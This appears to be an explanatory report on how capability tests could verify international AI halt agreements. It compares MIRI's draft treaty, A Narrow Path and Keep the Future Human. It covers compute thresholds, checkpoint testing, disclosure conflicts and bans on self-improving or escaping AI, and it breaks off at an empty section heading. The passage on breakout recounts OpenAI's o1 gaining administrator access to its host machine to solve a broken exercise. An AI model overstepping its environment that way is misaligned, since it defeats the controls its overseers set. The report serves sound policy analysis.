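# Capability evaluations as verification in international AI halt proposals

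## What an AI halt agreement has to verify

A halt agreement is an international agreement that forbids AI development beyond a set limit until the world meets stated conditions. Its purpose is to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. No halt agreement exists, but researchers have published several designs for one. Every design has to deal with the fact that a country that stops will want proof that its rivals have stopped too.

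The case for a halt starts from the fact that an automated process shapes an AI model's behaviour, and nobody can yet set the model's goals directly. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, argue that developers are not on track to solve this problem before someone builds a superintelligence, which could permanently disempower humanity, plausibly to the point of extinction. They do not claim this is certain, but argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would be far above the risk governments tolerate from, say, nuclear power. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) note in their review of treaty proposals, *International Agreements on AI Safety*, that experts disagree about how likely or how near such an outcome is.

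A halt also has to be international to accomplish much. Scher and colleagues guessed in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They concede that under a global halt, the world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, and secrets may leak through inspections.

Three published plans spell out how a halt might work. Scher and colleagues published a draft treaty in November 2025 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction risk from AI. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that forbids superintelligence, training runs above a fixed size and certain kinds of AI research. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti, Bilge and colleagues, 2024) aims to keep anyone from building superintelligence for at least 20 years, while governments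 set up an international oversight system and scientists learn to build powerful AI under human control. *Keep the Future Human* (2025), by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who directs the Future of Life Institute, would bar superintelligence and also any AI that is at once smarter than humans, autonomous and general-purpose.

MIRI's draft agreement relies mainly on monitoring AI chips for verification, with capability testing in a secondary role. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft proposes to control AI development "primarily by controlling the hardware used to train AIs". Member states must gather their AI chips into monitored facilities and let inspectors check what the chips are doing. The treaty's technical body may also test new models.

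### How developers make a model, and what an inspector can see

A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, plus a much shorter program that uses them to turn an input into an output. The largest models have hundreds of billions to trillions of weights.

Initial training sets most of those numbers. The developer starts with random weights and has the program repeatedly guess the next fragment of text across a vast body of writing. After each batch of guesses, the program adjusts the weights in the direction that would have made the guesses better. This computation is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOPs, each roughly one addition or multiplication. The computation that went into a model is the total number of FLOPs.

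Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision developers often use for training, and perhaps half that in practice. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would reach 10²² FLOP in two weeks. They would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the level above which MIRI's draft bans training outright. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the estimate Scher and colleagues use. Two thousand H100s could do that in a month and a half. Training a large model quickly therefore takes many specialised chips in one place, or at least well connected, and these are hard to hide.

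This is why most treaty proposals rely on a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. More computation tends to produce a more capable model, but this is an observed regularity, and Scholefield and colleagues report that some researchers therefore distrust compute as a measure of risk.

Post-training is any training after the initial run. The developer might show the model examples of good answers, or give it problems with checkable solutions and adjust the weights to favour the attempts that worked. Post-training turns a text predictor into an assistant or an agent that can carry out long tasks. It can add a good deal of capability with much less computation than the initial run, so it is hard to police by counting operations. Researchers disagree on whether a compute threshold should include it.

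Inference is the stage after training, when people use the model and its weights stay fixed. It often runs on the same chips as training, so an inspector must first establish whether a busy data centre is training a forbidden model or serving ordinary customers.

| Stage | Signs from outside | What an inspector with access could examine |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training | Chip purchases, construction, power draw | Chip activity, code, data, unfinished versions of the model |
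| Post-training | Few that distinguish it from other chip use | Code, training problems, successive versions of the model |
| Use | Power draw, a public product if there is one | Chip activity, records of use, the finished model |

Inspectors can find traces of chips and power use before a model exists. Code and data are ordinary files that are easy to copy and hide, so inspecting them depends on the developer's cooperation or an informant. Capability tests can't be run until there is a model to test.

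### From task to score to threshold

A capability evaluation ("test" for short) is a structured assessment of what an AI system can do, as distinct from what it tends to do. For example, a model that always refuses to write malicious software may still be able to write it.

Suppose the parties to a halt agreement worry about AI that could automate AI research, which is one of the things MIRI's draft aims to prevent. In a hypothetical test, the testers write 50 tasks. In one of them, the model receives a small training program and a computer with a single AI chip, and has eight hours to make the program reach the same accuracy with half the computation. A script measures the result, so nobody has to judge it. Because a model's output varies from one attempt to the next, the testers run each task four times. The model succeeds in 124 of 200 attempts, a score of 62%.

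That score has legal meaning only if the parties agreed on a threshold beforehand. They might have chosen 50%, for example, because experienced engineers scored that under the same conditions. A score above 50% would then be a trigger, the measured fact that sets off a legal consequence such as a ban or an inspection.

The government whose company built the model could reply in several ways. It could point out that fifty tasks are a small sample, and that the model's true success rate on tasks of this kind could plausibly lie anywhere from about 48% to 76%, a range that includes the threshold. More tasks would narrow the range, but good tasks take skilled people a long time to write.

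Parties would also dispute elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's best performance through prompting, tools or further training. Scholefield and colleagues point out that changing the prompt alone can shift results significantly. A team that gave the same model worse instructions might have measured 40% and reported no breach.

The parties could also disagree about what passing a test shows. Scholefield and colleagues discuss researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but a model that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A model that can answer questions about biology may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. Righetti would work backwards from the evidence that would convince a policymaker, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts with AI help could produce a bioweapon. Such a trial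 would be far more persuasive than a quiz, but slower and much harder to repeat for each new model.

### Four jobs for a test

In a halt agreement, a test could be used to trigger the ban, stop a training run in progress, revise a compute threshold, or support a decision to lift the halt. These uses require different evidence, so a test good enough for one may be useless for another.

The most direct use of capability evaluations is to trigger the ban. In many of the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed, test results decide whether a developer may continue to develop or deploy a model. A milder version appears in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a statement by 22 leaders and ministers. They want UN members to explore an institution that could, among other things, "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".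 But by the time a finished model exceeds the parties' limit, somebody already has it. Scher and colleagues argue that a halt must come before anyone has trained a dangerous system, because afterwards governments would have to control its use as well as further training, which would require more invasive measures. They add that the field has no reliable way to predict when a dangerous capability will appear.

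Testing during a run partly answers that objection. Developers save unfinished versions of a model, called checkpoints, during training, and an inspector can test those. According to MIRI, the draft treaty's technical body could request model data at specific checkpoints and pause the run if the findings were alarming. It would need to decide quickly, because training continues or chips sit idle while it deliberates. A checkpoint from the initial run has also had no post-training, so its score may understate the finished model's capabilities.

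Compute thresholds go out of date because better algorithms reduce the computation needed to reach a given capability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that this requirement falls by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP two years from now would reach a capability that takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP today. Tests of new models can show how far out of date a fixed limit has become, and MIRI's draft expressly provides for tests for this purpose. One bad measurement does limited damage here, because officials can look at the trend across many models and nobody is being accused of a violation.

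Lifting the halt requires the most verification. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions such as a field of alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) with a years-long record of success, and an established consensus that its methods work on superintelligence. Keep the Future Human's *We must not build AI to replace humans*, the web page for Aguirre's essay, is stricter still and rules out such systems "until we can guarantee they are secure". A capability score cannot provide that guarantee, because a high score shows that a system is powerful, not that it is safe, and a low score is little evidence about the next system. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, said in 2024 that tests could not yet certify a system as safe.

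Proposals also differ in who bears the burden of proof. If testers must prove danger before a ban applies, any doubt about a score favours the developer. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, whose earlier proposals Scholefield and colleagues also review, would instead make developers produce "affirmative evidence of safety", so the same ambiguous 62% would count against the model.

### The political position in late 2026

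Scher and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that the political will for the agreement they proposed did not exist. A year later, governments often discuss testing AI but have not agreed to a halt.

At a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on member states to begin discussions on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) lists common approaches to testing and "independent evaluation and oversight of advanced AI models" among the framework's elements. Guterres wants states to develop it within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He called for risk management and said explicitly that the aim was not to stop innovation. In September, however, he warned that isolated, unverifiable voluntary pauses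 would not address the problem, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which French President Emmanuel Macron launched on 9 November, has signatories but is less ambitious than a halt agreement. In the Government of the Netherlands' version, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers promise to support testing by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The Prime Minister of Canada's version, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), refers to urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch version adds "verification" to that list but gives no procedure for it.

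The declaration also sets no common risk limits, as Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, so an outside tester could report a score and no signatory would have to act on it. Six governments and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed on the first day, and by 23 November Macron counted 18 heads of state and government. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the Paris discussions, but neither the United States nor China signed at the launch, and MIRI's draft requires both as founding members.

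## How MIRI's draft agreement uses tests alongside compute limits

Under MIRI's draft agreement, the amount of computation in a training run determines whether the run is legal, so a country can break the agreement without anyone having tested its model. Capability tests have a smaller role. Officials can use them to pause a run they have already approved and to judge whether the compute limits are still set at the right level.

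### Who decides

Two bodies would run the agreement. The Executive Council begins with two members, the United States and China. It sets policy, adopts the budget and approves inspections of suspected sites, and it can act only when all its members agree. The Coalition Technical Body does the daily work under a Director-General, whom the Council appoints for four years and can recall. Its divisions include ones that track chips, check how they are used, control research and collect intelligence from member states. The draft doesn't list the duties of the Technical Reviews division, but the article on testing is titled "Coalition Technical Body Reviews", so the testers would presumably work there.

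Each Council member can veto any decision of the technical body. Scher and colleagues attribute the Council's small membership to geopolitical reality, since no AI agreement would work without the United States and China. They add that the agreement can adapt faster if fewer governments must approve a change. This is true only while the United States and China agree with each other.

### The limits on training

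The draft bars member countries from allowing any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval and monitoring, and runs below 10²² FLOP need neither. Post-training has a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP. That limit mainly affects models that predate the agreement, because the draft counts any further training of them as post-training.

*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* explains these numbers. It is an earlier version of the agreement that accompanied *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The drafters chose 10²⁴ FLOP because it was slightly below the scale of strong models in August 2025 and below the level at which they expected danger, with some margin for better algorithms. Models at the 10²² scale had so far seemed harmless. The post-training ceiling addresses the 50 to 100 models that developers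 had already trained above 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Many of these have public weights, so governments can't stop people from using them, but they can stop the large runs that would improve them.

All of these are judgements about what models of a given size can do, so the compute limits are based on evidence about capabilities from the start.

### One declared run under Article IV

Suppose a Chinese company wants to train a new model with 5 × 10²³ FLOP. That is half the legal maximum, and about a tenth of what OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took by the estimate Scher and colleagues use. A thousand H100s running at half their peak speed would finish in about twelve days. (If the company wanted to spend the same computation on improving a model from 2025, the agreement would forbid it, because the run would be post-training at five times the ceiling.)

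Before a training run starts, China reports it to the technical body, with all the training code, the training data and an estimate of the total computation. The body's staff can examine the data under supervision, either at the training site or through a secure channel, and their access is logged. If they get too little access, the body can refuse the run. The body also approves in advance a small set of changes the company may make to its procedure during the run.

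American and Chinese inspectors then go to the data centre. Both sides must approve the run in writing before training can begin. Either side can refuse or demand changes, and Article IV doesn't require it to give a reason. The inspectors check the code against a whitelist, the technical body's list of permitted AI techniques. Scher and colleagues explain that a new technique in the code would be evidence of forbidden research. The inspectors may not remove data or storage devices.

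Once training is under way, the technical body may ask for checkpoints, including the finished model, which makes testing possible. If monitoring shows "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", the body can order a pause until it considers the run safe. It can also pause a whole class of runs, so a finding in China could stop similar training in the United States.

The draft leaves the details of this monitoring to an unwritten annex. Article IV does not list worrisome capabilities or set a pass mark or a deadline for decisions. If a half-trained checkpoint completed 62% of a set of AI research tasks, the technical body would have to decide for itself whether that was worrisome. This vagueness would let testers act on something nobody had thought to list, without first having to prove a violation. The word "behaviors" also allows a pause because of what a model tends to do, such as deceiving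 its users. But a government that disliked an order to pause could easily call it arbitrary.

China could also veto an order to pause its own company's training run, since Council members can veto the technical body's decisions and the draft makes no exception for pause orders. Before the run starts, however, a single American refusal is enough to stop it. The United States therefore has the most power over a Chinese run before there is a model to test.

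Once training has started, the American side could use the dispute procedure, which gives China five days to explain itself, or threaten to refuse China's future runs. The threat may well be more effective, since every Chinese run above 10²² FLOP needs an American signature.

The technical body can exempt activities that its Director-General considers safe, such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles, and exempted runs may exceed 10²⁴ FLOP. Capability tests would be an obvious way to check that the resulting model is as narrow as its developer claims. The draft requires oversight of these large runs but doesn't specify a test.

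### What Article XIII adds

Article XIII allows the technical body to require tests of any model produced by declared, legal training. The body's own officials choose the methods and run the tests, either at its facilities or in a monitored data centre. The stated purpose is to find out whether the agreement's limits need revision. These include the training limits, the size at which countries must declare a chip cluster, the rules on chip use and the boundaries of forbidden research.

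For example, the technical body might test models trained with about 10²³ FLOP in each of three successive years. If algorithms have stopped improving, the scores should stay roughly level. If the third year's models do as well as earlier models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, some algorithmic progress has occurred despite the research ban, and the body could propose a limit ten times lower. The drafters expect that a ban may not stop all such progress, so they want the technical body to keep measuring it.

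These measurements are biased because every model in the sample comes from a developer who declared the run and used only whitelisted techniques. A cheating government might have better techniques, so the scores are only a lower bound on what 10²⁴ FLOP can achieve. The sample would also exclude models from runs below 10²² FLOP, since nobody has to declare those runs.

The drafters also want the technical body to track progress in elicitation. A new way of prompting could make an old model much better at some critical task without further training, so counting training operations would not reveal the improvement. The research ban might not prevent it either, because the research that Article VIII forbids concerns training methods and chips. The drafters' notes, however, suggest that the ban should also cover methods for running a finished model. Retesting old models with new prompts would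 detect the improvement directly.

Article XIII covers only models from declared training within the agreement's limits. Developers trained the strongest models of 2025 with far more than 10²⁴ FLOP, before any agreement existed, so the article doesn't cover them unless somebody trains them further. The technical body could still download and test those with public weights, but it would apparently need the owner's consent to test a private model. An extra sentence in Article XIII could extend it to these existing models.

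If an existing model turns out to be dangerous, it is harder to see what the technical body should do, because lowering the training limit would not affect that model. Scher (2025) acknowledged in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier working draft, that banning large training runs while allowing other uses works only if nobody has yet trained a dangerous model. Otherwise, governments would have to draw the line somewhere else. Under Article VII, the technical body could restrict how chips in monitored facilities operate, and operators would have to switch chips off if inspectors could no longer verify their use. These measures would not affect someone running public weights on a small, unmonitored cluster.

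### Why a violation needs no test result

For legal purposes, the draft defines superintelligence as AI whose cognitive performance is so superhuman that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Scher and colleagues use the more usual definition when they introduce the plan. An inspector could hardly test directly whether an AI meets the legal definition, and waiting for conclusive evidence would defeat the purpose of the agreement.

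Under Article II, the parties presume that anyone who develops AI without authorisation and in violation of the limits in Article IV is aiming to create superintelligence. So if a country secretly completes a run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, its rivals only have to show that the run exceeded the limit and was unauthorised. They don't have to obtain or test the model.

The presumption matters because Article XII allows countries to take "protective actions" against activities aimed at developing superintelligence in violation of the agreement. These can include sabotage by cyberattack and, as a last resort, military strikes on AI hardware. Without the presumption, the accused government could say that it had only wanted a better chatbot, and the dispute would depend on test scores.

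Evidence of a hidden run would come from intelligence agencies, whistleblowers or a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The host country must admit inspectors within 24 hours of the Council's call, but the Council has to agree unanimously. China could therefore block an inspection in China, and the United States would then have to rely on its own intelligence.

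The draft provides no way to rebut the presumption. If a government invited testers and they confirmed that its illegal model was weak, it would still be in breach. That result might make a military response harder to justify, because protective actions have to be necessary and proportionate. The wording is also unclear about an unapproved run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP. Such a run is below the banned level but breaks the approval rule, and Article II does not settle whether that violates the "limits" in Article IV, which would matter to a country facing an airstrike.

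The drafters would have preferred to limit capabilities directly. In their notes on Article IV, which the If Anyone Builds It draft also contains, they explain that they did not because nobody can confidently predict what a new AI will be able to do before it is trained. They use computation as a proxy because it is relatively easy to define and measure.

The difficulty of predicting a model's abilities is a strong reason to use compute when deciding whether to permit a training run, since officials have no model to test yet. Once the model exists, that reason no longer applies, and a test measures its abilities more directly than a FLOP count does. The case for a compute-based ban therefore also depends on the drafters' claim that governments must act before anyone has trained a dangerous model. If that claim is right, tests come too late to serve as the main limit, but they can still show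 that the compute limit is wrong.

The compute limit won't always separate dangerous models from harmless ones. A model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train is illegal even if it is harmless, unless the technical body exempts it. Inspectors could also approve a dangerous model that takes 9 × 10²³ FLOP, which would make it legal. The drafters accept that some harmless models will be banned. Tests are mainly useful for catching dangerous models below the limit.

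### Who sees the results

Suppose the technical body tests an American model and finds it is good at designing pathogens. Under Article XIII, officials from other countries may learn which tests the body ran, and the body may give them a summary of the results. They can access the model only if its owner agrees. MIRI describes the details of test results as secret by default, but the Director-General can release them if this may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction.

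Article X, by contrast, requires the technical body to give the United States and China all the information it receives or generates, without filtering or withholding any of it. This is meant to support the independent verification programmes that both countries must run. Read literally, the rule entitles China to the complete results for the American model, including the tasks, the model's answers and the prompts that produced them. It might even entitle China to the model's weights, since the technical body can receive checkpoints, which are a form of information.

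Lawyers could try to reconcile the two articles in two ways. They might argue that the summaries are for other member countries, while the United States and China get the full file. This fits the wording of Article X but makes it hard to keep the promise that countries will not gain access to each other's models. Or they might argue that Article XIII is a special rule for tests that overrides Article X, because Article X exists to help the two countries check compliance, while the tests in Article XIII exist to revise the limits. But China would be unlikely to trust an American model based only on a summary.

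A company that expects a rival government to read everything has a reason to help the testers as little as possible, which would lower the quality of the tests. Full disclosure could also spread dangerous knowledge, such as a prompting method that makes public models better at biology. But with summaries alone, neither government could check the testers' work. The drafters discuss the tension between publishing results and keeping secrets, but not this conflict between the two articles. A possible compromise is to give both governments the scores and methods, except for especially dangerous material, and to explicitly exclude model weights.

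### When an emergency limit expires

If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General can immediately change the training limits, the size at which countries must declare a cluster, or the boundaries of forbidden research. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. Because the Council decides by consensus, either the United States or China can make the change lapse by withholding its agreement.

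If tests showed that a model trained with 5 × 10²³ FLOP could do much of an AI researcher's work, the Director-General could lower the ban's threshold from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP. If the United States thought this was necessary but China thought the testers had exaggerated, the threshold would return to 10²⁴ FLOP on the thirty-first day, even though the evidence had not changed. The draft does not specify whether the Director-General could then issue the same change again.

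The drafters see the consensus requirement as a safeguard because it makes it harder for governments to relax the limits under short-term pressure. But it also makes the limits just as hard to tighten, which will be necessary if algorithms keep improving.

For runs above 10²² FLOP, inspectors reduce the damage when an emergency limit lapses. The United States could still refuse to approve any Chinese run between 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP, and China could do the same to American companies. This would not help if both governments wanted to continue the runs, or where the agreement doesn't require an inspector's approval. For instance, if tests showed that models trained with less than 10²² FLOP had become dangerous, the Director-General could lower the monitoring threshold for a month, but after that developers could again train such models without telling anyone.

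The drafters had reason to accept this weakness, since they expect powerful countries to join only if the agreement suits their security and economic interests. Neither the United States nor China is likely to let an international official permanently restrict its AI industry. Letting an emergency change stand until the Council votes it down would give test results more force, but it would probably make countries less willing to sign.

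### How the testing body changed between versions

In August 2025, Scher described a working draft with sixteen articles and a testing body called the IAIA, named after the IAEA. The IAIA would monitor medium-sized training runs to find out whether AI capabilities were increasing and why. The threshold for chip clusters was then about eight H100s, half the later figure.

In the *If Anyone Builds It* draft, the body became the International Superintelligence Agency, with a council of fifteen countries. Five are the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and a conference of all member countries elects the other ten. The November draft has the same numerical limits on training but changes who applies them.

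| | If Anyone Builds It draft | November 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Testing body | International Superintelligence Agency | Coalition Technical Body |
| Council | 15 countries, usually deciding by majority | United States and China at first, deciding by consensus |
| Run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | May start if the agency has not responded within 30 days | Needs written approval from US and Chinese inspectors |
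| Whitelist of techniques | No | Yes |
| Information about declared runs | Secret unless the agency finds a violation | Goes to the United States and China |
| Challenge inspection | Needs a majority | Needs consensus |
| Emergency change after 30 days | Lapses without a majority | Lapses without consensus |

According to the notes to the *If Anyone Builds It* draft, a central agency requires more trust, and countries might doubt its independence from its most powerful members. The notes mention an agreement that starts with the United States and China as an alternative, and the November draft takes this approach.

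The change made approval stricter. Under the earlier rule, a run could go ahead if an understaffed agency missed the deadline, although the agency could extend its review as often as it liked. But the earlier council was better able to act on a bad test result. A majority of its fifteen members could keep a lower limit in force over one government's objection, or send inspectors to a site the host country wanted to protect. In the November draft, either the United States or China can block both actions.

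The conflict over test results also dates from this revision. Article XIII is almost the same in both drafts, but it caused no such conflict in the earlier one because the agency kept information about legal runs to itself. The later draft added the rule that the United States and China receive everything.

Scher and colleagues published a shorter version in July 2026, in the conference proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. It has the same training thresholds and the same two initial Council members, but leaves the articles to the appendices of the original paper. Its main text refers to "coalition authorities" without naming the Coalition Technical Body. The omission is probably a result of shortening the paper, since MIRI's summary from May 2026 still assigns the testing to that body. The conference paper's main text covers training limits, chip monitoring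 and research bans, but does not describe capability tests.

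## How A Narrow Path and Keep the Future Human define and police prohibited systems

MIRI's drafters settled for computation as a proxy for an AI's abilities. A Narrow Path and Keep the Future Human also limit computation, but they forbid or restrict some systems based on their abilities as well. A regulator must therefore establish whether a particular system has a forbidden ability.

### The prohibitions in A Narrow Path

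ControlAI, a nonprofit that Andrea Miotti founded and directs, published *A Narrow Path* in October 2024. Phase 0 of the plan is a set of national laws and institutions that countries should introduce immediately. In the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, Miotti said that the target of 20 years without superintelligence is partly meant to make planners ask whether all the measures together would hold for that long, which is a harder question than whether each one helps a little.

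Miotti describes superintelligence as AI smarter than humans across a general range of tasks, and in many cases smarter than all humans combined. He accepts that no instrument shows when a system crosses that line. Phase 0 therefore also prohibits AI that improves other AI, AI that can break out of its environment, and "unbounded" AI, whose capabilities its developer can't predict. In Miotti's view, any of these could defeat a government's other limits. The same four bans appear in ControlAI's separate proposal for a national regulator, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, where they cover models of any size, including those too small to need a licence.

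### AI that improves AI

Miotti argues that if AI systems can improve themselves or each other, the changes will happen too fast for people to follow, and limits designed for the original system will soon mean little. His proposed ban on this covers only "found systems", his term for AI that developers find through mathematical optimisation instead of writing by hand. ChatGPT is a found system because an automated process set its weights. Humans may still improve AI, and handwritten programs may optimise other handwritten programs.

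Miotti's clearest example of a violation is GPT-4 helping considerably to develop GPT-5. Using AI to transcribe a meeting about AI development or to design chips would be legal. Much of the ordinary work at AI companies falls between these examples. The interviewer, Gus Docker, asked about an OpenAI researcher who uses code written by a language model to improve OpenAI's systems. Miotti said that such cases lie on a spectrum, and that companies like Anthropic and OpenAI were already using their models to speed up their engineers. He would require companies to have protocols against full recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly builds better AI, and to teach their staff about the danger. He would leave borderline cases to the courts.

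A capability test is of limited use for enforcing this ban. Testers could find out whether GPT-4 can do much of an AI researcher's work, but the violation is what the company did with the model. Evidence of that would be in code archives, records of the model's use and engineers' testimony. Even if an investigator found that a model wrote 70% of the code for its successor's training run, the regulator would have to decide whether that was considerable help, and Miotti offers no figure. A regulator could set one, but lines of code are a poor measure because one good idea from a model may matter more than thousands of routine lines.

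When the plan's authors posted a summary of *A Narrow Path* on an online forum, one reader objected that this ban wasn't worth including because it would address few additional dangers and would be either too unpopular to implement or too weak to be useful. The authors replied that the definition of found systems limits the ban to a very small subset of AI activities and leaves most harmless software alone. The rejoinder was that nearly all useful AI, including ChatGPT, consists of found systems, so the ban would still be fairly onerous.

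The rejoinder seems right. The definition protects ordinary software companies, but an AI company's engineers work on found systems, so they need to know how much AI help is allowed. A ban on any help would take away their coding assistants, while a ban on only complete automation would let a company hand over most of the work and keep a few people in charge. The reply doesn't settle where between these extremes the line should be.

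Regulators would also need a way to measure self-improvement. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) reports that a leading AI developer has proposed that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing body, measure recursive self-improvement.

### AI that can break out of its environment

Developers usually test AI in a restricted environment, such as a simulated computer with no access to the rest of the network. Miotti's example of a breakout comes from a September 2024 test of OpenAI's o1 model. OpenAI gave o1 a hacking exercise that was impossible to solve because of a fault in the set-up. The model gained administrator access to the machine that hosted the exercise, started a new environment and solved the exercise there, without leaving the server.

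People disagreed about whether that was really a breakout. Miotti argues that such disputes are why third parties should write the rules and third-party inspectors should apply them. The company would have to prove that its model can't break out. If it found that the model could, it would have to remove or constrain the ability, and if it could do neither, the model shouldn't exist.

Allowing the ability to be constrained complicates the test, because whether a model can escape depends on its environment as well as its skill. The same model might fail in a weakly secured environment and pass in a well-secured one, so a pass in the developer's own laboratory is little evidence of what would happen on a customer's computer. A regulator could license a model only for environments like the one in the test, but that would not work for a model with public weights.

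The wording of the ban also varies. ControlAI's general brief forbids systems that are "able to escape", so a regulator could act on a test result before anything had gone wrong. In the US and British versions of the brief, AI systems "must not escape". Read literally, those versions prohibit only the escape itself, so a model that could escape but hasn't would be legal. All three versions let the regulator object to access that the developer has allowed, if that access is too broad to be safe. This could matter more in practice than dramatic escapes, because people willingly give AI agents access to their email and calendars.

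### Unbounded AI

Miotti wants AI developers to be able to work out what a system can do before they build it, as an engineer can calculate how many cars a bridge will hold. He thinks they already can for narrow systems. If a developer trains a network only on medical images to detect cancer, and gives it no means of running code, the developer can be confident that it won't hack a computer. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is very powerful but can only produce protein structures.

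For a general-purpose model, the developer would have to show that the model lacks each capability of concern, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Miotti would let companies choose how to show this. They might use interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, or demonstrate that the training data contained no chemistry, provided the model hadn't inferred any chemistry from the rest of the data.

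That condition would be hard to meet. Recipes, detective novels and news reports all contain some chemistry, and a user could give the model a textbook after its release. An inspector would want to test the model as well as its data, and would need to repeat the tests after any further training.

Miotti believes it is possible in principle to set bounds on a general system, but says nobody has done it. Developers may still be discovering a model's abilities a year after testing it. A regulator that applied the ban strictly would therefore outlaw every general-purpose model on the market. Miotti and his co-authors may be willing to accept that, but it makes this ban much broader than the one on superintelligence, and companies would surely fight it.

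ControlAI's brief sets a somewhat easier standard. It forbids developing or deploying a system without a safety case, which it defines as a robust argument that the AI "won't use the capabilities of concern". A model might know how to make a pathogen and reliably refuse to help. It would fail a capability test, but it could have a good safety case. This would make the rule more practical, at the price of trusting the model's refusals to survive theft, tampering and further training. (The American version contains a slip that reverses the rule, since it says developers should not build such systems "unless a robust safety case cannot be made".)

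### Licences and the comparison with remote workers

ControlAI's brief would turn national AI institutes into regulators that issue licences. A developer would need a training licence for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the threshold at which MIRI's draft bans training. To get one, it would submit a plan for reducing risks, including a procedure for shutting the model down. Cloud companies and data centres would need a compute licence above 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, the peak speed of about a hundred H100s, and would have to track their hardware and know who their customers are. A hundred H100s running at half speed would take more than six years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, so the regulator would know about a data centre long before it could train a model that needs a licence.

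The application licence covers products based on a licensed model. Approval is automatic if the product doesn't significantly increase the model's capabilities. The brief doesn't specify who measures that increase, which would presumably require testing the model before and after the change. If a developer violates one of the four bans, the regulator can withdraw its licences, delete its AI systems and pursue criminal charges. A board of experts would define the thresholds and could order a shutdown.

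To catch small models that are unexpectedly capable, Miotti would have regulators compare AI with remote workers. The AI would attempt tasks that people are paid to do online, and if it outperformed them, the law would treat it as if it had crossed a compute threshold. He prefers this to the usual benchmarks, which mostly compare models with one another. He argues that an AI as competent as a human can also do AI research, so progress could suddenly accelerate at that point. He suggests that economists and the national AI institutes develop the tests.

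Politicians can understand the result of such a test, which is an advantage. But the idea leaves much unsettled, starting with which workers to compare the AI against. An AI might beat the average freelance translator and lose to a good one. Many freelancers also use AI themselves, so the human standard will rise as the models improve unless the testers forbid using AI. A model below the compute threshold also has no licence, so the regulator may not know there is anything to test.

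### International bodies and breakout time

National regulators can't stop a foreign rival, so Phase 1 adds international institutions. The International AI Safety Commission, which Miotti compares to the IAEA, would monitor stocks of computing hardware, check that each country has a licensing system and enforces the safety conditions, and let countries monitor one another. As Miotti describes it, the commission would largely supervise regulators. In China, for example, an international inspector would check whether the Chinese regulator was doing its job, and the Chinese regulator would handle the models.

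Monitoring would begin with existing methods, such as on-site inspections and measurements of data centres' power use. Later, chips might contain mechanisms that verify whether a training run has a valid licence and how much computation it has used. Miotti admits that a country could try to evade these checks by spreading a run across many data centres, but he argues that slow connections make this inefficient and that other countries should sanction anyone who tries it.

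The plan also limits the total computing power of each data centre to control what Miotti calls breakout time. The term comes from nuclear policy, where it means the time a country would need to produce enough material for a bomb once it decided to break the rules. For AI, it is the size of the forbidden training run divided by the speed of the available chips. A data centre limited to 10,000 H100s would need about six years to complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP if the chips ran at half their peak speed. If the owner smuggled in another 90,000 chips, the time would fall to about seven and a half months. Other countries would have that long to notice and respond, and nobody would need to test a model.

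Miotti called the cap "pretty high" but gave no figure. The calculation also assumes that the forbidden run stays the same size. If better algorithms cut the necessary computation to a tenth, the breakout time would also fall to a tenth.

Countries that join would share in the work of GUARD, the Global Unit for AI Research and Development. This international laboratory would have military-style security and could do more advanced research than private companies would be allowed to do. GUARD would share results with member countries once the results were proven safe. Docker pointed out that many of these results could also serve harmful purposes. Miotti agreed, and said that some would go only to governments. GUARD's release decisions would therefore depend on evidence about capabilities, as decisions about private models would.

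### A science of measuring intelligence

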